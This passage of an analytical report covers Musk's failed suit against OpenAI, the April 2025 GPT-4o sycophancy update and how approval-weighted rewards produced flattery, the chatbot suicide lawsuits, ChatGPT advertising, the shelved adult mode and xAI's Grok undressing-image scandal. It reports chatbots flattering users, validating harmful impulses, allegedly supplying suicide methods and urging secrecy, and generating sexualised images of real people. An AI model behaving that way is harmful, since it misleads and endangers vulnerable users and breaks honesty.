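Musk's case ended without a decision on any of this. A nine-person jury deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, so it did not bind Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, but she accepted it at once and dismissed the claims.

Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* gives the statute of limitations, the time a person has to sue, as three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Musk sued in August 2024, so the cut-off dates were August 2021 for the first claim and August 2022 for the second. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) gives November 2021 for the remaining claim, that Microsoft had aided the breach. Musk said he had understood the full extent of OpenAI's transformation only in 2023. The jury agreed with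 OpenAI that someone so close to its early years should have known much sooner.

The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about these time limits, The Decoder (2026) reported. They did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed a charitable trust or whether Altman had lied to his directors. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), William Savitt, OpenAI's lead trial lawyer, said the finding confirmed that the suit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". The jury made no finding about Musk's motives. Musk did own a rival lab, xAI, which he had launched before he sued, and that is a good reason to be wary of how his lawyers selected and framed the evidence. It is less reason to doubt the witnesses' sworn testimony, particularly Murati's and Sutskever's, since neither worked for him.

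Musk was equally wrong to treat the result as leaving only the date of the theft in question. He called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. There appear to be no reports of a filing or ruling in that appeal. The International Business Times article, from summer 2026, describes a different Ninth Circuit case, xAI's suit accusing OpenAI of stealing trade secrets about data centres.

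Musk's appeal looks unlikely to succeed. Appeals courts seldom overturn a jury's findings of fact, and Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that Gonzalez Rogers said there was so much evidence for this finding that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot". Shubha Ghosh, a law professor quoted in Syracuse University College of Law's *He Took Too Long*, said such rulings can be appealed only in very rare circumstances. If Musk did win, the court might have to decide whether OpenAI had broken a charitable trust, but it could do so without deciding what Altman told Murati about the lawyers.

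## Sycophancy and the chatbot harm lawsuits

Since August 2025, plaintiffs have sued OpenAI over harm to people who used ChatGPT, and several quote the safety researchers who resigned in 2024. They often complain of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when doing so contradicts the facts or goes against the users' interests. OpenAI has admitted to one serious episode of sycophancy, in April 2025, and published an unusually detailed account of how it happened.

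### How training on approval produces flattery

OpenAI described its training method in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company first trains a pretrained model on ideal answers written by people or other models. Then, during reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or safe, and others measure whether users like it. OpenAI chooses how much weight to give each signal.

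Users' approval is worth measuring because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But people can give a thumbs-up before they know whether the advice was good, and many enjoy hearing that they are right. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, a sycophantic model may exploit the quirks of the people who rate it, so its answers look better to them without being better.

An invented example shows how the weights matter. A user asks about a bad business plan, and the model can give an honest answer or a flattering one. The main reward signal gives the honest answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5. Users' thumbs give them 0.4 and 0.9. If *w* is the weight on users' thumbs, the totals are

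honest: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w*  
flattering: 0.5(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w*

At *w* = 0.2, the honest answer scores 0.72 and the flattering one 0.58. At *w* = 0.5, the scores are 0.60 and 0.70. They are equal at *w* = 0.375, and above that point the training pushes the model towards flattery, although nobody at the company asked for it. Several small changes can together cross that point even if none of them would alone.

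### The update of April 2025

OpenAI says that something like this happened to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. In April 2025 the company combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and more recent data. One was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally.

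Before the launch, OpenAI ran its standard automated tests, and the results generally looked good. It also ran A/B tests, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other users'. Those who got the new version seemed to like it.

The expert testers, experienced model designers who spent time talking to each new version, were less sure. In this stage, which the company informally called "vibe checks", none explicitly reported sycophancy. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy that could have confirmed or dismissed their concerns. It had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update with good scores, and it launched the update because users had responded well.

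The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched the early reactions over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation, and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

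### What OpenAI admitted

The company published its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and the longer one on 2 May. In the first it admitted that:

- it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time;
- the model's answers had become "overly supportive but disingenuous", and sycophantic conversations can cause distress.

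In the second it admitted that:

- the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, which raised safety concerns about mental health, emotional over-reliance and risky behaviour;
- staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", but the company had no specific test for it before a launch;
- its research on emotional reliance had not yet become part of the launch process;
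- launching despite the testers' unease was "the wrong call";
- its review of a model's general behaviour had been less robust and less formal than its review of the safety risks it already tracked;
- it had not announced the update in advance, and its release notes said too little about the changes;
- people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus.

The testers' unease appears only in the second account. Willison (2025), in his link-blog post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, called the first account "relatively thin" and compared the second to a good engineering report on a system failure. OpenAI chose what to include in both, and neither contains test data that an outsider could check. But OpenAI had little reason to falsely claim that it had ignored its testers' unease.

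It is therefore *borne out* that OpenAI launched this update despite some testers' misgivings because users liked it, and that the company had no test for the fault. OpenAI did not admit to launching early to meet a deadline, overruling its safety team or injuring anyone. The testers with misgivings were model designers judging how the model felt to use, and they had not reported a danger.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also said that behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could block future launches even when A/B tests looked good.

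### How many users show signs of distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) estimated the percentages of weekly ChatGPT users who show signs of a mental health crisis. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted these percentages into numbers of people, assuming about 800 million weekly users.

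| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Adding the rows together would count some people more than once, because some show more than one sign. Adding the weekly figures to get a yearly total could also count people repeatedly, because the same person may appear in many weeks.

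OpenAI made the estimates by writing detailed guides to what each kind of distress looks like in a conversation, checking its definitions with outside clinicians and searching real ChatGPT traffic for matches. With signs this rare, a small error rate can change the result greatly. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 960,000 of 800 million users really were planning suicide, and that OpenAI's system detected 720,000 of them but also wrongly flagged 0.06% of everyone else, or about 480,000 people. OpenAI would report 1.2 million, although 40% of those people were not planning suicide and the system had missed 240,000 who were. OpenAI's post gave no error rate, but it acknowledged that the company has to accept some false positives to find enough of the real cases, and warned that the estimates might change materially.

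The estimates also do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Some people in any population of 800 million will be suicidal in a given week, and OpenAI published no comparison with similar people who don't use a chatbot. The estimates are for October 2025, when the newer GPT-5 was the default, so they do not measure the effects of GPT-4o in April.

The post's better evidence about GPT-4o comes from psychiatrists and psychologists who compared its answers in difficult conversations with those of the updated GPT-5. They judged that the new model gave 52% fewer undesirable answers about suicide and self-harm, and 39% fewer about psychosis and other severe symptoms. The clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI chose the conversations because models were likely to fail in them, so the results don't show how often GPT-4o gave bad answers in ordinary use. But they do show that OpenAI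 could make a model considerably safer than GPT-4o in such conversations.

In the same October 2025 post, nearly three years after ChatGPT's public release, OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. Those tests had long covered suicide and self-harm.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Altman on 26 August, claiming wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (Watwe, 2025, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). They asked for damages and for court orders requiring age checks and parental controls. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* adds that they wanted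 OpenAI to delete models built from minors' conversations obtained without proper safeguards.

The family's lawyers at Edelson PC later expanded the case in their *First Amended Complaint*, alleging that ChatGPT gave Adam information about suicide methods, urged him to keep his thoughts from his family and offered to draft a suicide note. They also allege that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that OpenAI neither ended the conversations nor alerted anyone.

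The Los Angeles Times (2025) quoted the original complaint's allegation that Altman had moved up GPT-4o's launch to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible". The amended complaint alleges that Altman learned Google would present a new Gemini model on 14 May 2024, chose 13 May for OpenAI's launch and personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time to look for dangerous behaviour. OpenAI's own preparedness representative had already confirmed the one-week test. To support the claim that Altman overruled staff, the lawyers quote an employee's remark about planning the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. As quoted, the remark mentions neither Altman nor a request for more time, so this allegation is *untested*.

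A stronger argument in the complaint is that before the launch OpenAI tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single requests, though people in distress may talk to it for hours. The lawyers infer this from the GPT-5 system card, published in August 2025, which also reported scores for GPT-4o. On a test of refusing self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100% when testers sent a single harmful request, but 73.5% in conversations with several exchanges.

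On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote in a blog post that its safeguards work better in short exchanges and that in long conversations "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, ChatGPT might correctly refer someone to a helpline at first but give a harmful answer many messages later. The claim that ChatGPT's safeguards could weaken in long conversations is therefore *borne out*. OpenAI wrote that it had learned this "over time" but gave no date, so the allegation that it knew of the flaw and concealed it remains *untested*.

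The April update cannot have contributed to Adam's death, because he died about two weeks before OpenAI released it. His parents argue that GPT-4o was too agreeable from the start. OpenAI's admissions about the update give this some support, since its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while. But OpenAI also said that the main reward signal had kept sycophancy in check until the update.

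The lawyers overstate their case in places. They write that OpenAI had not acknowledged GPT-4o's safety problems before the lawsuit, but on 2 May, nearly four months earlier, OpenAI had published a post about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

### Whether OpenAI weakened its rules on suicide

The Raines' lawyers also accuse OpenAI of removing a safeguard twice, and quote its published rules for how the model should behave.

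| Date | OpenAI's written rule, as the complaint quotes it |
|---|---|
| July 2022 | Refuse requests for inappropriate content, including content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm |
| 8 May 2024 | Let users "feel heard and understood", encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources, and do not "change or quit the conversation" |
| 12 February 2025 | Self-harm is no longer on the list of disallowed content; "take extra care in risky situations", do not encourage or enable self-harm, and never quit the conversation |

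The lawyers read the 2022 rule as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but its wording is narrower. Someone who writes that they feel suicidal hasn't asked for content that promotes suicide, and the quoted text contains no instruction to turn that person away. The later rules also included an instruction to offer crisis resources, which a bare refusal would not do.

The new rules are still open to a serious objection. OpenAI had instructed the model never to leave the conversation, but the model's safeguards weakened as conversations went on. The instruction makes more sense for a trained counsellor, who can judge when to call for help. The complaint cites an open letter of September 2025 in which clinicians recommended that ChatGPT immediately tell a suicidal user that it is not human, that it cannot provide the support they need, and that they should contact someone they trust or a crisis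 line. This response would avoid both a flat refusal and an open-ended conversation.

The documents establish what OpenAI changed in its written rules and when, but whether the changes made users less safe is disputed. The lawyers say OpenAI's internal data showed a sharp rise in crisis conversations after May 2024, but they allege this "on information and belief", a legal phrase meaning they believe it but don't know it first-hand.

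### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI responded to the Raines' lawsuit in court in November 2025. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company denied ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and attributed the harm at least partly to his "misuse" and "unauthorised use" of the product. OpenAI's terms forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm. The company also said Adam had told ChatGPT that he had had suicidal thoughts since he was 11, that people he trusted had ignored his appeals for help, and that a higher dose of his medication had made him worse.

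*OpenAI Disputes Liability in Teen Suicide Case*, a summary of the filing by the news aggregator Particle.news, adds that OpenAI counted more than 100 times when ChatGPT had directed the teenager to help. The company also invoked Section 230, a US law that protects online services from liability for content that other people provide.

The terms-of-service defence is a weak answer to the charge of poor design, because if people in crisis predictably ask a chatbot about suicide, a contract term will not stop them. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in "the very way it was programmed to act". The evidence about Adam's history is a stronger defence, because the family has to show that ChatGPT contributed to his death, not only that it gave dreadful answers.

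The full logs could show how often ChatGPT encouraged Adam to get help and what it said afterwards. OpenAI accused the family of quoting the logs selectively and gave the court fuller transcripts, but these are under seal. ChatGPT could have directed him to help more than 100 times and still failed many times over thousands of messages. Whether it caused or contributed to his death is still *disputed*.

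OpenAI changed the product while it defended itself. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that, a week after the Raines sued, OpenAI said it would send some sensitive conversations to a model that applied its safety rules more consistently. It later introduced parental controls. These changes show that more safeguards were possible, but a company might add them after a lawsuit whether or not it thought the old product was at fault.

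### The seven suits of November and the state of the cases

In November 2025, seven more plaintiffs or families sued OpenAI in California. Four of the cases concern the deaths of Amaurie Lacey, 17, Zane Shamblin, 23, Joshua Enneking, 26, and Joseph Ceccanti, 48. Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin sued over psychological harm to themselves. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers in all four death cases accuse OpenAI of breaking California's law against encouraging suicide, and in Shamblin's case also of manslaughter. These accusations are part of civil negligence claims, not criminal charges.

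The seven cases should not count as seven separate sources on OpenAI's testing. The same two groups of lawyers, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, jointly brought all seven. The lawyers blame an "intentional decision to curtail safety testing" in both Tech Justice Law's *Amended Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2025) for Brooks and its amended complaint of the same title for Irwin. Each plaintiff may know first-hand what ChatGPT wrote to them or to a relative, but not what happened inside OpenAI before the launch.

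On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy combined these seven cases with the Raines' and four others in the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. Murphy found only that the cases were complex and suitable for one judge to manage. He paused all twelve until that judge was in place. During the pause, neither side could challenge the legal basis of a claim or ask the court to make the other side hand over documents.

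In a related case, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT fed his delusions that she was spying on him. Her estate sued OpenAI in state court, and his sued in federal court. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that federal judge Richard Seeborg allowed both suits to continue in April 2026, because ChatGPT might have contributed to one death and not the other. He did not decide whether it had contributed to either.

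The number of suits has kept growing. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026 for allegedly making unfounded claims that ChatGPT was safe, and that private plaintiffs filed four more cases in San Francisco the same day. One of the private suits concerns the death of a 15-year-old, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). Florida had sued in June. The eight states share outside lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages.

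It is unclear whether any of the ChatGPT cases has a trial date or has settled. No judge appears to have ruled publicly on whether OpenAI tested GPT-4o properly, and no internal documents from these cases seem to be public.

Some cases could also end without such a ruling, as Musk's did. Product liability law applies to products, and OpenAI has described ChatGPT in court as a "software based service". National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) calls this argument decisive if a court accepts it, although ordinary negligence claims might survive. The closest precedent, a Florida mother's suit against Character.AI, another chatbot company, passed its first legal challenge in May 2025, but the parties settled before the court reached the merits, as Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* notes.

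### Complaints that cite the resignations

Many of the plaintiffs' lawyers use departing researchers' claims as evidence against OpenAI. The Raines' lawyers quote Leike on "shiny products" and Saunders on "rushed and not very solid" safety work. The states also rely on whistleblowers and on the compute pledge that OpenAI allegedly broke. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, another plaintiff cites the departures of Leike and Sutskever to argue that the company abandoned its safety commitments.

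A complaint does not corroborate Leike by quoting him. His post was public and damaging to OpenAI, so lawyers suing the company would have quoted it whether he was right or wrong. Since the quotation is about equally likely in both cases, applying the odds formula barely changes the odds that he was right. Repeating the quotation in twenty complaints would not change this.

The quotation can also become less accurate as lawyers reuse it. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) says that after Leike's warning Altman agreed there was more to do, but "instead" rushed GPT-4o to market. Leike posted his warning four days after the launch, so the launch could not have broken a promise Altman made in response. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) gives the same sequence. It also quotes OpenAI's admission about "overly supportive but disingenuous"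 answers as if it described GPT-4o in general, but OpenAI was describing the April 2025 update, which it began to withdraw within four days.

The Raines' complaint has similar problems. The family's lawyers say that the GPT-4o launch "triggered" the resignations of Sutskever and Leike, but Leike wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders for some time, and Sutskever had stopped working at the company six months earlier. They place Saunders's remarks after the launch without mentioning that he had left three months before it. They also present Leike as revealing that OpenAI failed to honour its compute pledge, but his post did not mention the pledge.

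Tracing the main allegations to their sources shows which ones add anything to what the researchers had already said.

| Allegation | Source | New evidence on safety at OpenAI? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety came second to products | Leike's post | No |
| OpenAI rushed safety work | Saunders's interview | No |
| GPT-4o had one week of testing | Press reports from July 2024 | No; OpenAI's representative had confirmed it |
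| Altman overruled safety staff | None that supports it | No |
| OpenAI changed its rules on suicide | OpenAI's published rules | Yes |
| GPT-4o did worse in longer conversations | OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 | Yes |
| Safeguards weaken in long conversations | OpenAI's post of August 2025 | Yes |

All the new evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications and was available without a lawsuit. The suits might still produce more. An email in which a tester asked for another week and Altman refused, or sworn testimony from that tester, would be far better evidence than another citation of Leike's post.

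### Leike's warning and ordinary users

Leike was writing mainly about preparing for far more capable models, not about teenagers, flattery or mental health. A chatbot that praises a bad business plan doesn't show that the company is unprepared for superintelligence. A company could also protect distressed users very well while neglecting Leike's research entirely.

The April 2025 failure is even consistent with OpenAI having concentrated on larger dangers. The company wrote that the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users, and that it checked whether its most advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A safety team with limited time might reasonably put those risks first and miss a change in the chatbot's personality.

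Sycophancy is a small case of the problem Leike's field studies. OpenAI wanted a helpful model, rewarded it partly for pleasing people, and got one that pleased them at the expense of helping them. If the company can miss this in a product it tests every few months, it has reason to worry about subtler faults in more capable systems. OpenAI also disclosed that it had used its deception tests mostly to track progress rather than to block launches directly. Deception matters a great deal for Leike's concern because people cannot easily oversee a capable model that misleads them.

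Altman has defended a different way of preparing. At a TED conference on 11 April 2025, an interviewer asked him about the safety staff who had resigned. He pointed to OpenAI's track record and said the company learns to build safe systems by releasing them and getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low". Two weeks later OpenAI released a faulty update, noticed the problem within days and withdrew the update, which is roughly how Altman's approach is meant to work. But about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and some relied on it for deeply personal advice, so the stakes were low only compared with those of a future, more powerful model.

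The decision to launch that update is the best evidence from this episode for Leike's claim about priorities. OpenAI gave users' approval more weight than its own testers' doubts. A company that put products first would be expected to do that, but one that cared about safety might also have trusted its measurements over a vague impression. The quick withdrawal fits either kind of company too, since the flattery had become embarrassing as well as potentially harmful. OpenAI decided to launch the update eleven months after Leike left, so the decision is weak evidence of how the company was treating his team's work when he resigned.

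## Warnings about advertising, sexual content and weak chatbot safeguards

Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI on 9 February 2026, the day the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She feared that advertising would give OpenAI another reason to reward answers that users liked, a practice that had already caused it trouble in April 2025. The press reported two other warnings that week, one about OpenAI's plan to let ChatGPT write erotica and one about the state of safety work at xAI, Elon Musk's lab.

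None of the publicly named critics was a safety researcher in the narrow sense. Hitzig is an economist and poet, according to Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of “Facebook” path* (2026). She spent two years helping shape how OpenAI built and priced its models, and also guided some early safety policies. Ryan Beiermeister, who opposed the erotica plan, was OpenAI's vice-president of product policy. Devin Kim, who is suing xAI, was an engineer there. Two other former xAI employees spoke anonymously, so readers can't tell whether either of them worked on safety. Hitzig's lack of a narrow safety research role hardly matters for her warning, since someone who worked on pricing is well placed to judge how advertising revenue might affect a company.

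### Advertising in ChatGPT

In the essay reprinted as DT Next's *OpenAI is making the mistakes Facebook made. I quit*, Hitzig accepted that AI is expensive to run and that advertisements can help pay for it. But she objected to advertising based on people's conversations with ChatGPT. She argued that people had told it about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs partly because they thought it had no ulterior agenda, and that such advertising could manipulate them "in ways we don't have the tools to understand".

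She claimed that OpenAI seemed to have stopped asking the questions she had joined to help answer, and that it might already be eroding its own principles by tuning ChatGPT to bring people back every day. She based the second claim on press reports. A breach is also hard to prove because the principle, as she describes it, forbids OpenAI to maximise engagement *solely* for advertising revenue, and a company can nearly always give another reason for wanting people to use its product. ChatGPT's flattery of users in April 2025 is poor evidence of a breach because ChatGPT had no advertisements then.

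Hitzig predicted that OpenAI would follow its rules at first and break them later. She based this on Facebook, which had promised users control over their data and a vote on policy changes, then abolished the votes. The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer regulator, found that privacy changes Facebook had advertised as giving users more control had made private information public. She wrote that Facebook's changes happened gradually, so a few months of good behaviour by OpenAI would be only weak evidence against her prediction.

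OpenAI had announced its rules on 16 January. The rules in the table come from The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT*, and most of the later developments come from Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Monetization With Visual Ads And Branding Tools*.

| Rule in January 2026 | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Only the free and Go plans carry advertisements | Unchanged |
| Advertisements are labelled and do not influence answers | OpenAI says this is still true, including for its new picture advertisements |
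| They appear at the end of an answer | OpenAI was about to test picture advertisements alongside image generation |
| OpenAI does not sell conversations to advertisers | Advertisers can send OpenAI their own sales data, but this does not mean that OpenAI sends them conversations |
| None appear near health, mental health or politics | OpenAI describes controls for sensitive conversations, and outside firms are helping to test where advertisements appear |
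| None appear for users who say they are under 18 or whom OpenAI predicts may be | The January promise covered only the test phase |

OpenAI matches advertisements to what a user is discussing. 444's *Ami elkerülhetetlen volt* (2026), a Hungarian article based on Axios's reporting, reports that this personalisation is on by default, but users can switch it off. Hitzig was right that OpenAI would base advertising on people's conversations, but the company had said so three weeks before she resigned.

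OpenAI's advertising business has since grown quickly. *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*, a Reuters report in The Standard, says that more than 100,000 advertisers have used it and that the October expansion brought the total to 89 countries. OpenAI said in August that advertising was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. The incentive Hitzig described is now much larger than when she left, but that doesn't show that OpenAI has given in to it.

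The picture advertisements may depart slightly from the rule about placement. The "business-sponsored agents" that OpenAI began testing with selected US advertisers in September could matter more. A user can see where ChatGPT's answer ends and an ordinary advertisement begins, but an entire conversation with a sponsored agent may be advertising. OpenAI had said in January that it planned advertisements that users could ask questions, so the agents don't clearly break a promise. OpenAI is also exploring "more native ways" for businesses to reach users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 New Countries* (2026). A "native" advertisement usually resembles the material around it, so users would depend more on the label to recognize it.

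Outsiders could check the most important rule, that advertising must not influence answers, without OpenAI's help. They could put the same questions to the same model from accounts with and without advertisements, and count how often each group's answers recommended an advertiser. A consistent difference would be good evidence that advertising had influenced the answers. Until someone publishes such a test, the main evidence that OpenAI is keeping this rule is the company's own assurance.

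OpenAI did not respond when Scripps News asked for comment after Hitzig resigned. She had asked for more than published principles, including a board of independent experts and users' representatives with binding authority over which conversations OpenAI could use for advertising. Altman's change of mind gives her some support. He had once said it was easy to imagine a dystopian future in which ChatGPT told people what to buy. Although this was an opinion rather than a promise, it shows how far the company's attitude to advertising had moved by January 2026.

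### The sexual-content mode

Altman announced in October 2025 that ChatGPT would write erotica for adults who had verified their age. He said OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world", according to NDTV's *OpenAI Abandons ChatGPT's Adult Mode, Days After Shutting Down Sora*. The company planned to launch this "adult mode" in the first quarter of 2026.

Beiermeister opposed "Adult Mode". She said she had warned that it would harm users' well-being and endanger children, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI fires executive who opposed ‘Adult Mode’ for alleged discrimination* (2026).

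OpenAI never launched the mode. It first postponed the launch in favour of more urgent work, then confirmed to the Financial Times in March 2026 that the plan was on hold indefinitely. Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reports that staff feared unhealthy attachments to the chatbot and the exposure of minors to sexual material. Investors saw considerable risk for little gain. OpenAI also faced a technical problem, because it had trained its models to avoid sexual conversations and now had to train them to do the opposite. In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the mode still had no launch date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content.

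OpenAI said it put the mode on hold to study the long-term effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding, and to concentrate on other products. Thubron notes in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* that the company had given the second reason a few days earlier for closing its video app, Sora. Only the first reason supports Beiermeister, because OpenAI was in effect admitting that it had announced the mode before it knew enough about the effects. But nobody can tell how much her arguments influenced the decision, since she had been gone for almost three months and other staff had raised similar objections.

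The hold also means that her prediction of harm may never be tested directly. Some later evidence concerns how well OpenAI protects minors in general. On 8 October 2026, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* that the campaign group Common Sense Media had found failures in five areas of OpenAI's service for teenagers. This is a reason to worry about any feature that depends on OpenAI handling minors well, but it doesn't show that age checks would have failed to keep teenagers out of the adult mode.

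The reason for Beiermeister's dismissal is a separate dispute. OpenAI dismissed her in early January, accusing her of sexual discrimination against a male colleague, according to the Wall Street Journal's sources as summarised in Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026). She called the accusation "absolutely false". OpenAI said her dismissal was unrelated to her opposition to adult mode.

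Headlines that pair Beiermeister's opposition to the mode with her dismissal encourage readers to assume that one caused the other. OpenAI's later retreat doesn't help show why she was dismissed. She could have been right about the mode and still have treated a colleague unfairly, or OpenAI could have used a false complaint to get rid of a critic. The complaint file would be useful evidence, as would a comparison with how OpenAI treated other senior staff who opposed the mode.

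### Safety at xAI and the Grok images

The two anonymous former xAI employees spoke to The Verge in February 2026, by which time half of xAI's twelve founders had left. According to AI News' *Is safety dead at xAI* (2026), one said, "Safety is a dead org at xAI". The other said that Musk was trying to make Grok, the company's chatbot, "more unhinged" because he regarded safety as censorship. Futurism's *Safety Last* also quotes the charge that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company".

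They said this after the scandal that seemed to prove them right. Just before Christmas 2025, Grok gained a button for editing any image on Musk's social network X, according to Antena 3's *UE interzice aplicațiile care „dezbracă” oameni*, a Romanian report based on the news agency AFP. Users began asking it to undress people in photographs, including children. The scale is uncertain because the available figures measure different things:

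- AI News puts the number of sexualised images at more than a million.
- Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites a count of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.
- The research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week after Christmas. It found people in "minimal attire" in 53%, according to Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok*, and it relied on another AI model to estimate ages.

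The two employees already knew about the scandal when they made their claims, so it cannot be used to test those claims as predictions. It is still evidence of weak safeguards, but even someone who knew little about xAI's safety work might have given a similar explanation afterwards.

Kim may have warned xAI in advance. He sued in California in June 2026, saying that he had repeatedly told his supervisors that xAI was neglecting safety in developing Grok. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports his allegation that the company fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present his concerns to its leaders. The editing button appeared about three months later. His account is still an allegation, and dated emails or slides would show whether he foresaw this kind of misuse or was worried about something else.

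Staffing is the best evidence for the former employees' broader point. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report, published before their remarks, that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents. She compares this with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users late that year. So few people would struggle to test even a well-designed system, and Grok could alter pictures of real people and post the results publicly.

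MEXC's *Everyone's job is safety* (2026) reports that Musk answered the criticism by saying that everyone's job is safety. Like OpenAI's case for spreading its safety researchers across other teams, this reply works only if somebody still has the time and authority to stop a bad release. The reported size of xAI's team and the launch of the editing button suggest that nobody at xAI had both. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reports that Musk attributed some of the departures to a reorganisation meant to speed up the work.

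Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who had led research and safety at xAI, left the same week without complaining publicly. He thanked Musk and promised to stay close to the team, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). Like Sutskever's farewell to OpenAI, Ba's is only weak evidence against the critics' accounts, and he also had his own record to defend.

X first responded publicly to the scandal by blaming users. It warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, as Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports. By 15 January, X had also told Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, that it had stopped the Grok account on X from creating intimate images of people. According to Ofcom, xAI, now called SpaceXAI, also blocked images of real people in revealing clothes on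 the separate Grok service. It later stopped British users from making pornography there or having sexually explicit conversations with its companion chatbots.

These restrictions count against the literal claim of "zero safety", though the main ones followed a public scandal and may not have fully worked. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that an investigation had found such material still on Grok. Reuters also found that Grok made sexualised images of people even when the user said they had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. CNA doesn't date the Reuters test, so the test can't show whether the January fix failed.

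### What the regulators have found

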